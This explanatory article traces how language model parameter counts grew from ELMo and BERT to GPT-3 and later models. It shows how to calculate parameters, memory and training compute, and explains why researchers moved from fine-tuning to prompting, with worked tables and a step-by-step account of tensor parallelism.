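# The growth of language model parameter counts since ELMo and BERT, and the move from fine-tuning to prompting

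## What a parameter count is and what it costs

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, or a sentence with some words hidden, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next or fill the gap. It computes these probabilities by multiplying and adding a large set of stored numbers called parameters. Training sets their values by running the model on a large amount of text, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The number of parameters, or parameter count, is the usual measure of a model's size.

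Language model parameter counts grew about a thousandfold from 2018 to 2022. The larger version of Google's BERT, released in 2018, had 340 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020, had 175 billion, and within two years several organisations had built models with hundreds of billions. Over the same period, researchers moved from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on labelled examples of each task, to prompting the largest models, which means writing the task into the input and leaving the parameters unchanged. Much of the reason is the memory and arithmetic needed to fine-tune models of that size, both of which can be calculated with a few formulas.

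### Where the parameters sit

A language model's input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models since BERT are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. It then passes the vector through a stack of *L* layers, each of which changes the numbers.

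The parameters sit in three places. A table of word embeddings holds one starting vector for each token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of *V* tokens takes V·d parameters. Inside each layer, the attention part lets a token's vector take in information from the other tokens in the text. It uses four square grids of numbers, each *d* by *d*, for 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part of the layer then works on each vector separately: it stretches the vector to four times its width, applies a simple non-linear function, and shrinks it back. That takes two grids of 4d² each, or 8d² in all. A layer therefore has about 12d² parameters, and the whole model has

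N ≈ 12·L·d² + V·d

The formula leaves out some minor terms and assumes the standard proportions, but it lands very close.

| | BERT-large | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers (L) | 24 | 96 |
| Width (d) | 1,024 | 12,288 |
| Vocabulary (V) | 30,000 | 50,257 |
| Layers' parameters, 12·L·d² | 302 million | 173.9 billion |
| Embeddings, V·d | 31 million | 0.6 billion |
| Total (N) | 333 million | 174.6 billion |

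*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives 340 million parameters for the larger BERT model. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gives 355 million for the same model and 174.6 billion for GPT-3. Published counts of the same model can therefore differ by several per cent. Some of the variation in the literature comes from how embeddings are counted. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) excludes them from its parameter count, N, because this gave a cleaner relation between model size and prediction error.

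GPT-3 is four times as deep as BERT-large and twelve times as wide. Because the parameter count grows with the square of the width, GPT-3's layers hold 576 times as many parameters in total. How a developer divides a given total between depth and width matters little, so the parameter count alone can stand in for a whole design. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 very wide layers had a prediction error within 3% of that of a 48-layer model of roughly equal size.

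When a paper omits the parameter count, researchers can usually calculate it from the number of layers, L, and the width, d. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected the sizes of 238 notable systems for *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*. They describe calculating the count as straightforward and much less uncertain than estimating the compute used to train a model. Researchers can't use this method when a developer keeps L and d secret.

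### Memory to run a model and memory to train it

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. A finished model loses little or no quality when it runs with 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter instead of 32. At 2 bytes each, BERT-large's parameters take up about 0.7 GB and GPT-3's about 350 GB. Running a model also requires working space, which *transformer math*, a guide from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, estimates at no more than 20% extra. Researchers run and train these models on graphics cards (GPUs), and a high-end card of 2019 had 32 GB of memory. One card could hold dozens of copies of BERT-large, but GPT-3's parameters alone needed eleven.

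Engineers now often shrink a finished model's parameters below two bytes each by rounding them to 4 bits. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) did this for a model of a trillion parameters, which cut the memory it needed by about 75%.

Training takes far more memory, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for every parameter. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on saving memory, calculates the amount needed for what was then the usual method. That method combines Adam, a popular algorithm for updating parameters, with mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps the values being updated in 32.

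| Stored for each parameter | Purpose | Bytes | BERT-large | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parameter, in 16 bits | Computing the predictions | 2 | 0.7 GB | 350 GB |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | How the error would change if the parameter changed | 2 | 0.7 GB | 350 GB |
| A 32-bit copy of the parameter | Single updates are so small that 16 bits would round many of them away | 4 | 1.3 GB | 700 GB |
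| Momentum | A running average of recent gradients, which steadies the direction of the updates | 4 | 1.3 GB | 700 GB |
| Variance | A running average of squared gradients, which sets the size of each parameter's step | 4 | 1.3 GB | 700 GB |
| Total | | 16 | 5.3 GB | 2.8 TB |

Training also needs memory for the activations, the intermediate results of a prediction, which the computer keeps until it has worked out the gradients. The parameters of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion of them, take 3 GB to store, and the table's five items take 24 GB in total. Rajbhandari and colleagues put its activations at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts of a thousand tokens each. Recomputing most activations when they are needed, instead of storing them, cuts that to about 8 GB but adds about a third to the computation. Even so, ordinary training methods ran out of memory on a 32 GB card at around 1.4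 billion parameters, a limit that BERT-large is well under and GPT-3 exceeds by a factor of 125.

When a model's training state no longer fits on one card, engineers have to divide its 16 bytes per parameter among many cards, which then spend part of their time exchanging data. GPT-3 needs at least 88 cards of 32 GB, before counting any activations. Newer cards hold more, but larger models can still exceed the memory of eight of them. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, calculates that a model of 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 GB, or 140 GB on each of eight cards that hold only 80 GB.

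The figure of sixteen bytes per parameter applies to one training setup, and a developer can choose another. Kaplan and colleagues were short of memory, so they trained their models above a billion parameters with an algorithm that uses less of it than Adam.

### Computing

Researchers measure the computing behind a model in FLOP, single additions or multiplications. A good estimate for a training run is

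C ≈ 6·N·D

where D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from counting what each parameter does. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which is 2 FLOP per parameter per token. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradients. At every layer it needs the gradient for the parameters and also the gradient for the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the error on to the layer below. Each of these costs about as much as the prediction did, which adds 4.

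The estimate ignores the step in which attention compares tokens with one another. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, that step increases the computation by a fraction of about n/(12·d), where n is the length of the text in tokens. For GPT-3, with n = 2,048, the increase is 1.4%.

GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in training, so C ≈ 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1×10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues put BERT-large at 5.3×10²⁰ FLOP by the same method, about 590 times less. By EleutherAI's rule of thumb, an Nvidia A100, a card from 2020, sustains about 1.2×10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training. At that rate, one card would need 51 days for BERT-large and 83 years for GPT-3.

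A model's parameter count N does not determine its training compute on its own, because developers choose the amount of training text D separately. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with BERT-large's design, and a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 both took around 4.5×10²¹ FLOP to train. The GPT-3 version had more than seven times as many parameters but was trained on about a seventh as much text.

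Running a finished model takes only the first 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, about 350 billion FLOP per token for GPT-3. Speed is often limited by reading memory rather than by arithmetic. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) starts with the simplest case, one card serving short texts. For each new token, the card reads every parameter from its memory once, which takes the same time whether it is serving one request or a hundred. Providers therefore process many requests together, up to the point where the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Grouping requests lowers the cost of each token, but each token still takes at least as long as one read through the model. A larger model is therefore more expensive to run and, unless the provider spreads it over more cards, slower.

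### Total and active parameters

The models discussed so far are dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token, so one parameter count is enough. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs two counts, one for all its parameters and one for those used per token.

The difference lies in the feed-forward part of the layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router scores each expert for the token, the *k* highest-scoring experts process it, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. A model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token, which leaves out the experts the router did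 not pick.

Suppose a layer has 12d² parameters, and its feed-forward block is replaced with eight experts of the same size, of which a router picks one for each token. The layer now stores 4d² parameters for attention and 64d² for the experts, or 68d² in all, but each token still passes through only 12d². Storage grows almost sixfold while the arithmetic stays practically the same. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how best to configure mixture-of-experts models, reports more generally that additional experts add almost no computation and that their main drawback is the extra memory.

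Memory use depends on a model's total parameter count, while computation depends on its active count, the number of parameters used for each token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and running the model takes about 2. The two counts can differ widely. Moonshot AI lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), so it stores sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does about 40% less arithmetic per token.

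Some methods reduce the memory needed to run a model. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a mixture-of-experts model of about 750 billion parameters on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. Even at just under half a byte per parameter, the files take up 337.6 GiB, so most of the model has to be on disk at any given moment.

It is less settled whether total or active parameters better predict what a model can do. For factual knowledge, the evidence favours the total. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models of known size on 1,400 questions of graded obscurity. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. These are correlations across models that also differ in their data and training.

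Jha and colleagues tested how readily models memorise their training text. They trained dense and mixture-of-experts models with equal active parameters on the same number of tokens, repeating smaller and smaller sets of text to reach that number. Dense models with 80 million parameters could be trained on about eight repetitions before their performance declined. Mixture-of-experts models with 80 million active parameters began to decline at four, and by 32 they performed worse than the dense ones. In this respect they resembled dense models with the same total number of parameters. The largest model had 8.5 billion total parameters, which is small by current standards.

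The total is still a poor guide to how much text any single model has memorised. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates a lower bound on a model's size from how well it has memorised well-known texts. For one model with a trillion total parameters, the method could establish only that it had at least 111 billion. Total parameter counts for mixture-of-experts and dense models are different quantities, so a chart that plots both on one axis can mislead.

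### One task, done by fine-tuning and by prompting

Fine-tuning and prompting both begin with pretraining, the first and by far the longest training run, in which the model learns to predict text without human labels. BERT learned to recover the 15% of tokens that were hidden in each passage. GPT-3 learned to predict each token from those before it. BERT is an encoder, which turns text into vectors and does not write text, whereas GPT-3 can continue any text it is given.

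Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to sort film reviews into positive and negative, a task called sentiment classification. They put a special marker in front of each sentence and took the vector that the last layer produces at the marker's position, which has 1,024 numbers for BERT-large. They added a small output layer, with only 2,048 parameters, that turns this vector into a probability for each of the two labels. Then they trained the whole model, including the new layer, on 67,000 labelled sentences, going through the set three times. The fine-tuned model classified 94.9% of the test sentences correctly. Each of their fine-tuning runs took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, or a few hours on a graphics card. This run was quick because, by the formula, it takes only about 10¹⁶ FLOP at a generous 25 tokens per sentence, some fifty thousand times less than pretraining.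 Fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the model that does only this task, so a second task needs another labelled set and another copy.

To do the same job by prompting, a user describes the task in the input. The text might start with an instruction to say whether a review is positive or negative, followed by some labeled reviews, and end with the new review and a blank for its label. The model computes how probable "positive" and "negative" are as continuations, and the more probable word is the answer. No parameters change, so the same copy of the model can then translate a sentence. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot when the input contains several worked examples, typically 10 to 100, one-shot when it contains one, and zero-shot when it contains only the instruction.

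For a model of GPT-3's size the memory sums weigh heavily on this choice. Fine-tuning all of its parameters takes the full 2.8 TB, and storing the result takes another 350 GB for each task. Prompting needs the 350 GB once. (Brown and colleagues gave a different reason for not fine-tuning GPT-3: they wanted to measure what one model could do across tasks.)

Prompting takes more computation each time someone uses the model. Suppose a review is 30 tokens long and the instruction and examples add 1,000. GPT-3 processes all 1,030 tokens at 350 billion FLOP each, while a fine-tuned BERT-large processes only the 30 at less than 1 billion each. The prompted answer therefore takes about 18,000 times as much arithmetic. If the provider saves the intermediate results for the part of the prompt that never changes, the ratio drops to about 500.

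## 2018: ELMo, GPT, BERT and fine-tuning

Language models began to grow much faster around 2018. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a survey of 139 systems built between 1952 and 2021, found that language model sizes doubled about every year and a half until some point between 2016 and 2018, and every four to eight months after that. These rates are rough because the survey is small and leans towards models built to test how large a model could get.

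The period of faster growth began in 2018 with ELMo, OpenAI's first GPT, and BERT. The three models had between about 94 million and 340 million parameters. ELMo's developers kept its parameters fixed and trained a separate network for each task, while the developers of GPT and BERT fine-tuned the language model itself.

### ELMo: a frozen model feeding a task network

Before ELMo, most language systems started from word vectors, which represented a word with the same list of numbers wherever it appeared. "Play" had one vector, whether the sentence was about baseball or the theatre. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which computed a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the whole sentence.

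ELMo is a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. It processes a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. One half runs from left to right and learns to predict the next word, and the other runs from right to left and learns to predict the previous one. Each half has two layers. ELMo produces three vectors for each word. It builds h₀ from the word's letters, and h₁ and h₂ come from the first and second layers.

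To use ELMo on a task, the researchers froze its parameters and built a second network that took a weighted sum of the three vectors as extra input:

ELMo vector = γ · (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The task network learned the weights *s*, which add up to one, and the scale γ. The rest of its design depended on the task, and researchers had spent years developing a different network for each one.

Adding ELMo improved results on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried. One was SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, where each answer is a stretch of the passage. ELMo raised the F1 score, which measures out of 100 how well the words of the predicted answer overlap with the correct one, from 81.1 to 85.8. It also reduced the need for labelled data. On semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom in a sentence), a system trained with ELMo on 1% of the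 examples did about as well as one trained without it on 10%.

In most cases, the team first trained ELMo for one pass on the task's own text, ignoring the labels, and then froze its parameters. This raised accuracy on one task from 88.9% to 89.5% but made no difference to sentiment classification.

The ELMo paper, by Peters and colleagues, gives no parameter count. AllenNLP, the website where the team released the model, gives 93.6 million, as does *Large Language Models*, a set of textbook slides from artint.info. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) lists ELMo at 180 million without explaining the count. AllenNLP also released a version with 13.6 million parameters, about a seventh as many. It scored 83.6 on semantic role labelling, against 84.6 for the full model.

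### GPT: fine-tuning the language model itself

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the separate task network in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained a transformer to predict the next token, added one small output layer, and then trained all the parameters on each task's labelled examples. They don't give a parameter count either. The model has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 40,000, so the formula for a transformer's parameter count gives 116 million, close to the 117 million that people usually quote.

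OpenAI pretrained GPT on about 7,000 unpublished books, going through them 100 times, which took a month on eight GPUs. It put the total at 0.96 petaflop-days, or 8.3×10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI acknowledged that this took a lot of compute but said it only had to be done once, since it was releasing the model. Fine-tuning usually took three passes over the labelled examples, with a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, of 6.25×10⁻⁵.

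Tasks that involve several pieces of text did not need a new network. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, for example, Radford and colleagues joined the two with a separator token and gave them to the model as a single text.

The fine-tuned model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. It scored 72.8 on GLUE, which combines nine language tasks into one score, compared with 68.9 for the best earlier system, which used ELMo. Most of its advantage came from pretraining. The same network averaged 74.7 across eight tasks with pretraining and 59.9 when trained only on the labelled examples. The fine-tuned model did worse than earlier systems on RTE, a task with about 2,500 training examples.

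Radford and colleagues also tried the model without any fine-tuning. They added the word "very" after a film review and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The more probable word was correct about 80% of the time, compared with 91.3% accuracy after fine-tuning. People later called this procedure zero-shot prompting, but the team used it to study why pretraining helped.

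### BERT, step by step

Devlin and colleagues gave BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, the same number of layers and the same width as GPT so that they could compare the two. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million. The largest transformer they had found in earlier work had 235 million.

BERT differs from GPT mainly in which tokens it can use. GPT computes each token's vector from that token and those to its left. A model that used both sides could not learn by ordinary next-word prediction, because the word it had to predict would already have influenced the vectors of its neighbours. Devlin and colleagues got around this by hiding words. The whole procedure went as follows:

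1. Pick 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. Replace 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with a random word, and leave the other 10% alone. "My dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple". Train the model to recover the original word at every picked position. The mixture is there because the mask marker never appears in later tasks, so a model that had only ever made predictions at markers would be poorly prepared for them.
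2. In the same run, show the model two passages and train it to tell whether the second followed the first in the source. Half of the time it did, and otherwise it was a random passage.
3. Repeat for a million batches of 256 inputs, about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia.
4. Add an output layer for the task. For SQuAD this is just two vectors, one that scores each token as the start of the answer and one that scores it as the end. The answer is the span with the highest sum.
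5. Train the whole model on the labelled examples for two to four passes, with a learning rate between 2×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁵. The peak rate in pretraining was 10⁻⁴, so each fine-tuning update was smaller and the parameters stayed closer to their pretrained values.

Pretraining took four days for each model, on 16 of Google's TPU chips for BERT-base and 64 for BERT-large. Google rents these chips in groups of four, called Cloud TPUs, so BERT-large took 1,536 Cloud TPU hours. Fine-tuning for SQuAD took about half an hour on one Cloud TPU. Google released the pretrained models, so a group with a single graphics card could fine-tune them.

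Pretraining at this scale has since become cheap. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who reports beating the benchmark score of GPT-2, OpenAI's larger 2019 model, with three hours of training that cost about $73. Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000.

BERT's gains over GPT were large, especially on tasks with few labelled examples. The table shows test accuracy on two GLUE tasks and the average over eight of the nine.

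| | MNLI (392,000 training examples) | RTE (2,500 training examples) | Average of eight tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System using ELMo | 76.4 | 56.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT | 82.1 | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| BERT-base | 84.6 | 66.4 | 79.6 |
| BERT-large | 86.7 | 70.1 | 82.1 |

Both tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another. On SQuAD, a combination of seven BERT-large models reached an F1 of 93.2, above the human score of 91.2. SQuAD 2.0, a harder version, adds questions that the passage does not answer. A single BERT-large scored 83.1 on it, 5.1 points better than the previous best system but below the human score of 89.5.

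BERT-base and GPT are nearly the same size, so size can't explain the difference in their results. Part of it comes from BERT's training data, which was about four times larger. To isolate the effect of direction, Devlin and colleagues pretrained a left-to-right version of BERT-base on the same data and compared it with an otherwise identical masked version. The left-to-right model scored 77.8 against 87.9 on SQuAD, which tests finding answers in a passage, and 77.5 against 86.5 on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing. Using the context on both sides of a word helped much less on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, where the scores were 82.1 and 83.9.

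### Model size and frozen vectors

Devlin and colleagues also pretrained BERT at several sizes and fine-tuned each one. Their table lists layers and widths, which the formula converts to approximate parameter counts. The scores are accuracies on development sets, which are labelled examples kept out of training to compare versions of a system.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
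| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 768 | 44 million | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 768 | 66 million | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| 12 | 768 | 108 million | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 182 million | 85.7 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 333 million | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |

Every increase in size improved results on every task, even MRPC, which has only 3,600 labelled examples. This was surprising in 2018, as one might expect a model with hundreds of millions of parameters to overfit such a small set. But the gains were already shrinking. Going from 44 to 108 million parameters added 6.5 points on MNLI, and then tripling the size added 2.2.

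Earlier researchers had found mixed benefits from larger pretrained models when they used them as frozen features, as with ELMo. Devlin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning allowed tasks to benefit from larger models. They did not test this directly, but they compared fine-tuning with frozen features at one model size on named-entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

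Fine-tuned BERT-base scored 96.4 on the development set. In the frozen version, BERT-base processed the text once, and a new two-layer recurrent network trained on the vectors from its last four layers scored 96.1. Using only the last layer gave 94.9, and using only the initial word embeddings gave 91.0.

The 0.3-point gap is small, and the frozen method has a practical advantage because the pretrained model processes the training text only once, after which many experiments can reuse the stored vectors with little compute. This is one task, and all the good systems scored about the same on it, so the result can't show that freezing would do as well elsewhere. But it does suggest that people preferred fine-tuning partly for convenience, since it needed only an output layer, while the frozen method needed another network.

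### What a benchmark score measured

Benchmarks in this period included training data as well as a test. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is positive, and whether two questions mean the same thing. The training sets ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples. Teams trained their systems on them in any way they liked, ran the systems on the test inputs, and uploaded the predictions to a website for scoring. The correct answers for some of the tasks had never been public.

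The score therefore depended on both the pretrained model and the training recipe. For each GLUE task, Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates and kept the best one on the development set. Fine-tuning BERT-large on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so they ran it several times from different random starting points and kept the best run. For SQuAD, they first fine-tuned on another question set, TriviaQA, and then combined seven models. A single BERT-large without TriviaQA had a development F1 of 90.9 and the full recipe had 92.2, though both count as results for BERT.

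Devlin and colleagues did not use BERT on WNLI, a GLUE task with 634 training examples that asks what a pronoun refers to. Every trained system had done worse than always giving the more common answer, so they submitted that answer for every example.

### RoBERTa: the same size, trained for longer

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), at Facebook and the University of Washington, tested in *RoBERTa* how much of BERT's performance depended on how it was trained. They kept BERT-large's number of layers and width but dropped the task of predicting whether one passage follows another, chose new words to hide each time a passage came up, used full-length passages throughout, and processed 8,000 passages per batch instead of the 256 used by Devlin and colleagues. A larger vocabulary raised the parameter count slightly, to 355 million. Pretraining took about a day on 1,024 graphics cards.

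| | Text | Batches | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 1,000,000 small | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 100,000 large | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 100,000 large | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 300,000 large | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 500,000 large | 90.2 | 89.4 |

RoBERTa's training recipe added 3.6 points on MNLI, more than the 2.2 that Devlin and colleagues had gained by tripling BERT's parameters. The scores are all from single models on development sets, so the comparison is fair. Liu and colleagues got two-thirds of the 3.6 points before adding any new text. However, even their shortest run processed about three times as many passages as BERT's, and their longest processed sixteen times as many, so much of the gain came from more computing.

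"RoBERTa: A Robustly Optimized BERT Pretraining Approach" (2019) concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". It also questioned the gains other researchers had reported over BERT. XLNet, a 2019 model with a new pretraining objective, had trained on nearly ten times as much text as BERT, which made it hard to tell how much the objective had contributed.

Devlin and colleagues found that dropping BERT's next-passage task hurt performance, but Liu and colleagues later found that dropping it made no difference or helped slightly. Liu's group suspected that the earlier experiment had removed the task but kept its paired passages.

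RoBERTa's official GLUE score was 88.5, eight points above BERT-large's, but the two scores are not directly comparable. RoBERTa's entry combined five to seven models for each task. For three tasks the team started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, and they recast another as a ranking problem, which made it much easier. On WNLI they used a reformatted dataset and a different training objective and scored 89.0, while BERT had scored 65.1 by giving the same answer to every example.

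### ALBERT and DistilBERT: fewer parameters

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) designed *ALBERT* to match BERT's results with fewer parameters, because memory is limited and the time processors spend exchanging data in training grows with the parameter count. ALBERT stores one layer's parameters and reuses them for every layer. It also shrinks the table of word embeddings by giving each token 128 numbers and then expanding these to the model's full width. At BERT-large's width, this cuts the table from 31 million parameters to 4 million.

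ALBERT-large has 18 million parameters to BERT-large's 334 million, but it went through the training text only 1.7 times faster because it still had to run 24 layers for each token. The most accurate version of ALBERT has 12 layers with a width of 4,096. It stores 235 million parameters, and would need about 2.5 billion if its layers didn't share weights. It beat BERT-large by 1.4 points on MNLI and 8.4 on RACE, a set of English exam questions from Chinese schools, but took three times as long to go through the training text.

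Sanh and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, reduced both by using distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one. For each hidden word, their small model, DistilBERT, learned from both the correct word and the probabilities that BERT-base gave to every candidate. In "this is the beginning of a beautiful ...", for instance, BERT-base gives high probabilities to both "day" and "life", which is more informative than a single answer. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and six layers, which Sanh and colleagues initially copied from every second layer of BERT-base. Training took about 90 hours on eight graphics cards.

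After fine-tuning, DistilBERT averaged 77.0 on GLUE's development sets, against 79.5 for BERT-base, and ran about 60% faster. A question-answering version took up 207 MB on a phone. The loss in accuracy varied by task, and on RTE, which has little training data, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 59.9%.

It is unclear how much of this came from distillation. In Sanh and colleagues' tests, leaving out BERT-base's probabilities lowered the average GLUE score by about three points. But the six-layer model in Devlin and colleagues' size experiment, which had the same shape as DistilBERT and ordinary pretraining, scored 81.9 on MNLI and 91.3 on SST-2, the film-review task. DistilBERT scored 82.2 and 91.3. The teams fine-tuned their models differently, so the similar scores may be partly a coincidence.

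## 2019 to early 2020: from 1.5 billion to 17 billion parameters

While some researchers were making BERT smaller, four companies were building models between 4 and 50 times the size of BERT-large. The parameter count of the largest language model grew from 1.5 billion to 17 billion in a year.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training text | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
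| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB | Not published |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB | 512 graphics cards |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 750 GB | Sections of a 1,024-chip TPU supercomputer |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | Same kind as Megatron-LM | 256 graphics cards |

### GPT-2: testing a model on tasks without training it for them

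In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four models to predict the next token, as GPT does. They had 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest was GPT-2. Earlier language models had mostly learned from one kind of text, such as news or fiction. For variety, OpenAI collected about 8 million documents from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and that had a score of at least three from other users.

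The team wanted variety because web pages contain many examples of people doing tasks. For instance, an English article may quote a French sentence and then translate it. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to do some of these tasks because doing so helps it predict the text. A user could then get a translation by giving the model the beginning of a text in which a translation comes next.

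| Task | Text given to GPT-2 | GPT-2's score | Other systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions about a passage (F1) | The passage, the earlier questions and answers, and "A:" | 55 | Close to 89 for a system built on BERT |
| Summarising news (ROUGE, overlap with a human summary) | The article and "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | 32.8 for the best trained system, 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
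| Translating French into English (BLEU, overlap with a human translation) | Example pairs of sentences, then a new sentence | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system that learned without translated pairs |
| Answering factual questions | Example questions and answers, then a new question | 4.1% correct | 30% to 50% for systems that search documents |

OpenAI called all of these tests zero-shot, but the last two had worked examples in the input and would now count as few-shot.

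GPT-2 did worse than the trained systems on every task in the table. In summarising, it barely beat picking three sentences at random. The prompt "TL;DR:" did help, since removing it lowered the score to 15.0. The model's most impressive result was in reading comprehension, where it matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on 127,000 question-and-answer pairs, though it often answered a "who" question with any name from the passage. Radford and colleagues called its zero-shot performance "far from use-able" for practical purposes.

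"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, emphasizes how scores changed with model size. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only after reading the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 46.0% for the smallest model to 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2% for the three larger ones. On factual questions, the smallest model got no more than 1% right. To check whether the models had seen the test passages in training, the researchers removed every LAMBADA passage that shared eight consecutive words with the training text. The largest model's accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

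OpenAI planned to fine-tune GPT-2 on GLUE but was unsure whether the model's extra size and training data would make up for its reading text only from left to right, which BERT had shown to be a disadvantage.

### Why larger models no longer fitted on one card

GPT-2 was already too large to train on one card by the usual method. Its training state took 24 GB and its activations 8 GB, and Rajbhandari and colleagues count about 6 GB more for a temporary buffer in which the software gathers the gradients before exchanging them with other cards. The total of 38 GB exceeded the 32 GB on the largest cards of the time. Some free memory was also unusable because it was in scattered pieces, and in extreme cases training failed with over 30% of the memory still free.

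Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, could fit a model of 1.2 billion parameters on a 32 GB card.

The standard way to train on many cards was data parallelism, in which every card holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of text. The cards then average their gradients so that all the copies make the same update. Adding cards this way speeds up training but does not reduce the memory each card needs. To reduce it, engineers had three ways to split the model's training state across cards.

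### Tensor parallelism: splitting every layer

In tensor parallelism, each card holds a slice of every layer. Shoeybi and colleagues, at Nvidia, chose the slices so that the cards would need to communicate as little as possible. Take the feed-forward part of a layer, which multiplies a vector by one grid of numbers to stretch it, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second grid to shrink it. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the first grid stretches it to (3, −2, 2, 1). The function replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives (3, 0, 2, 1). The second grid has the rows (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the output is the sum of these rows, each multiplied by the matching number:

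3·(1, 0) + 0·(2, 1) + 2·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1) = (4, 3)

Two cards can do this as follows:

1. Card 1 holds the half of the first grid that produces the first two numbers, and the first two rows of the second grid. It computes (3, 0) and then 3·(1, 0) + 0·(2, 1) = (3, 0).
2. Card 2 holds the other halves. It computes (2, 1) and then 2·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1) = (1, 3).
3. The cards exchange their results and add them: (3, 0) + (1, 3) = (4, 3).

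The two GPUs communicate only once, at the end of the feed-forward block. If each GPU had instead held half of the inputs to the first matrix, it would have computed only part of each intermediate value. The GPUs would have had to add these parts before applying the non-linear function, because applying it to each part separately gives a different answer. Attention already consists of several independent heads, so each GPU can take some of them. A whole layer needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

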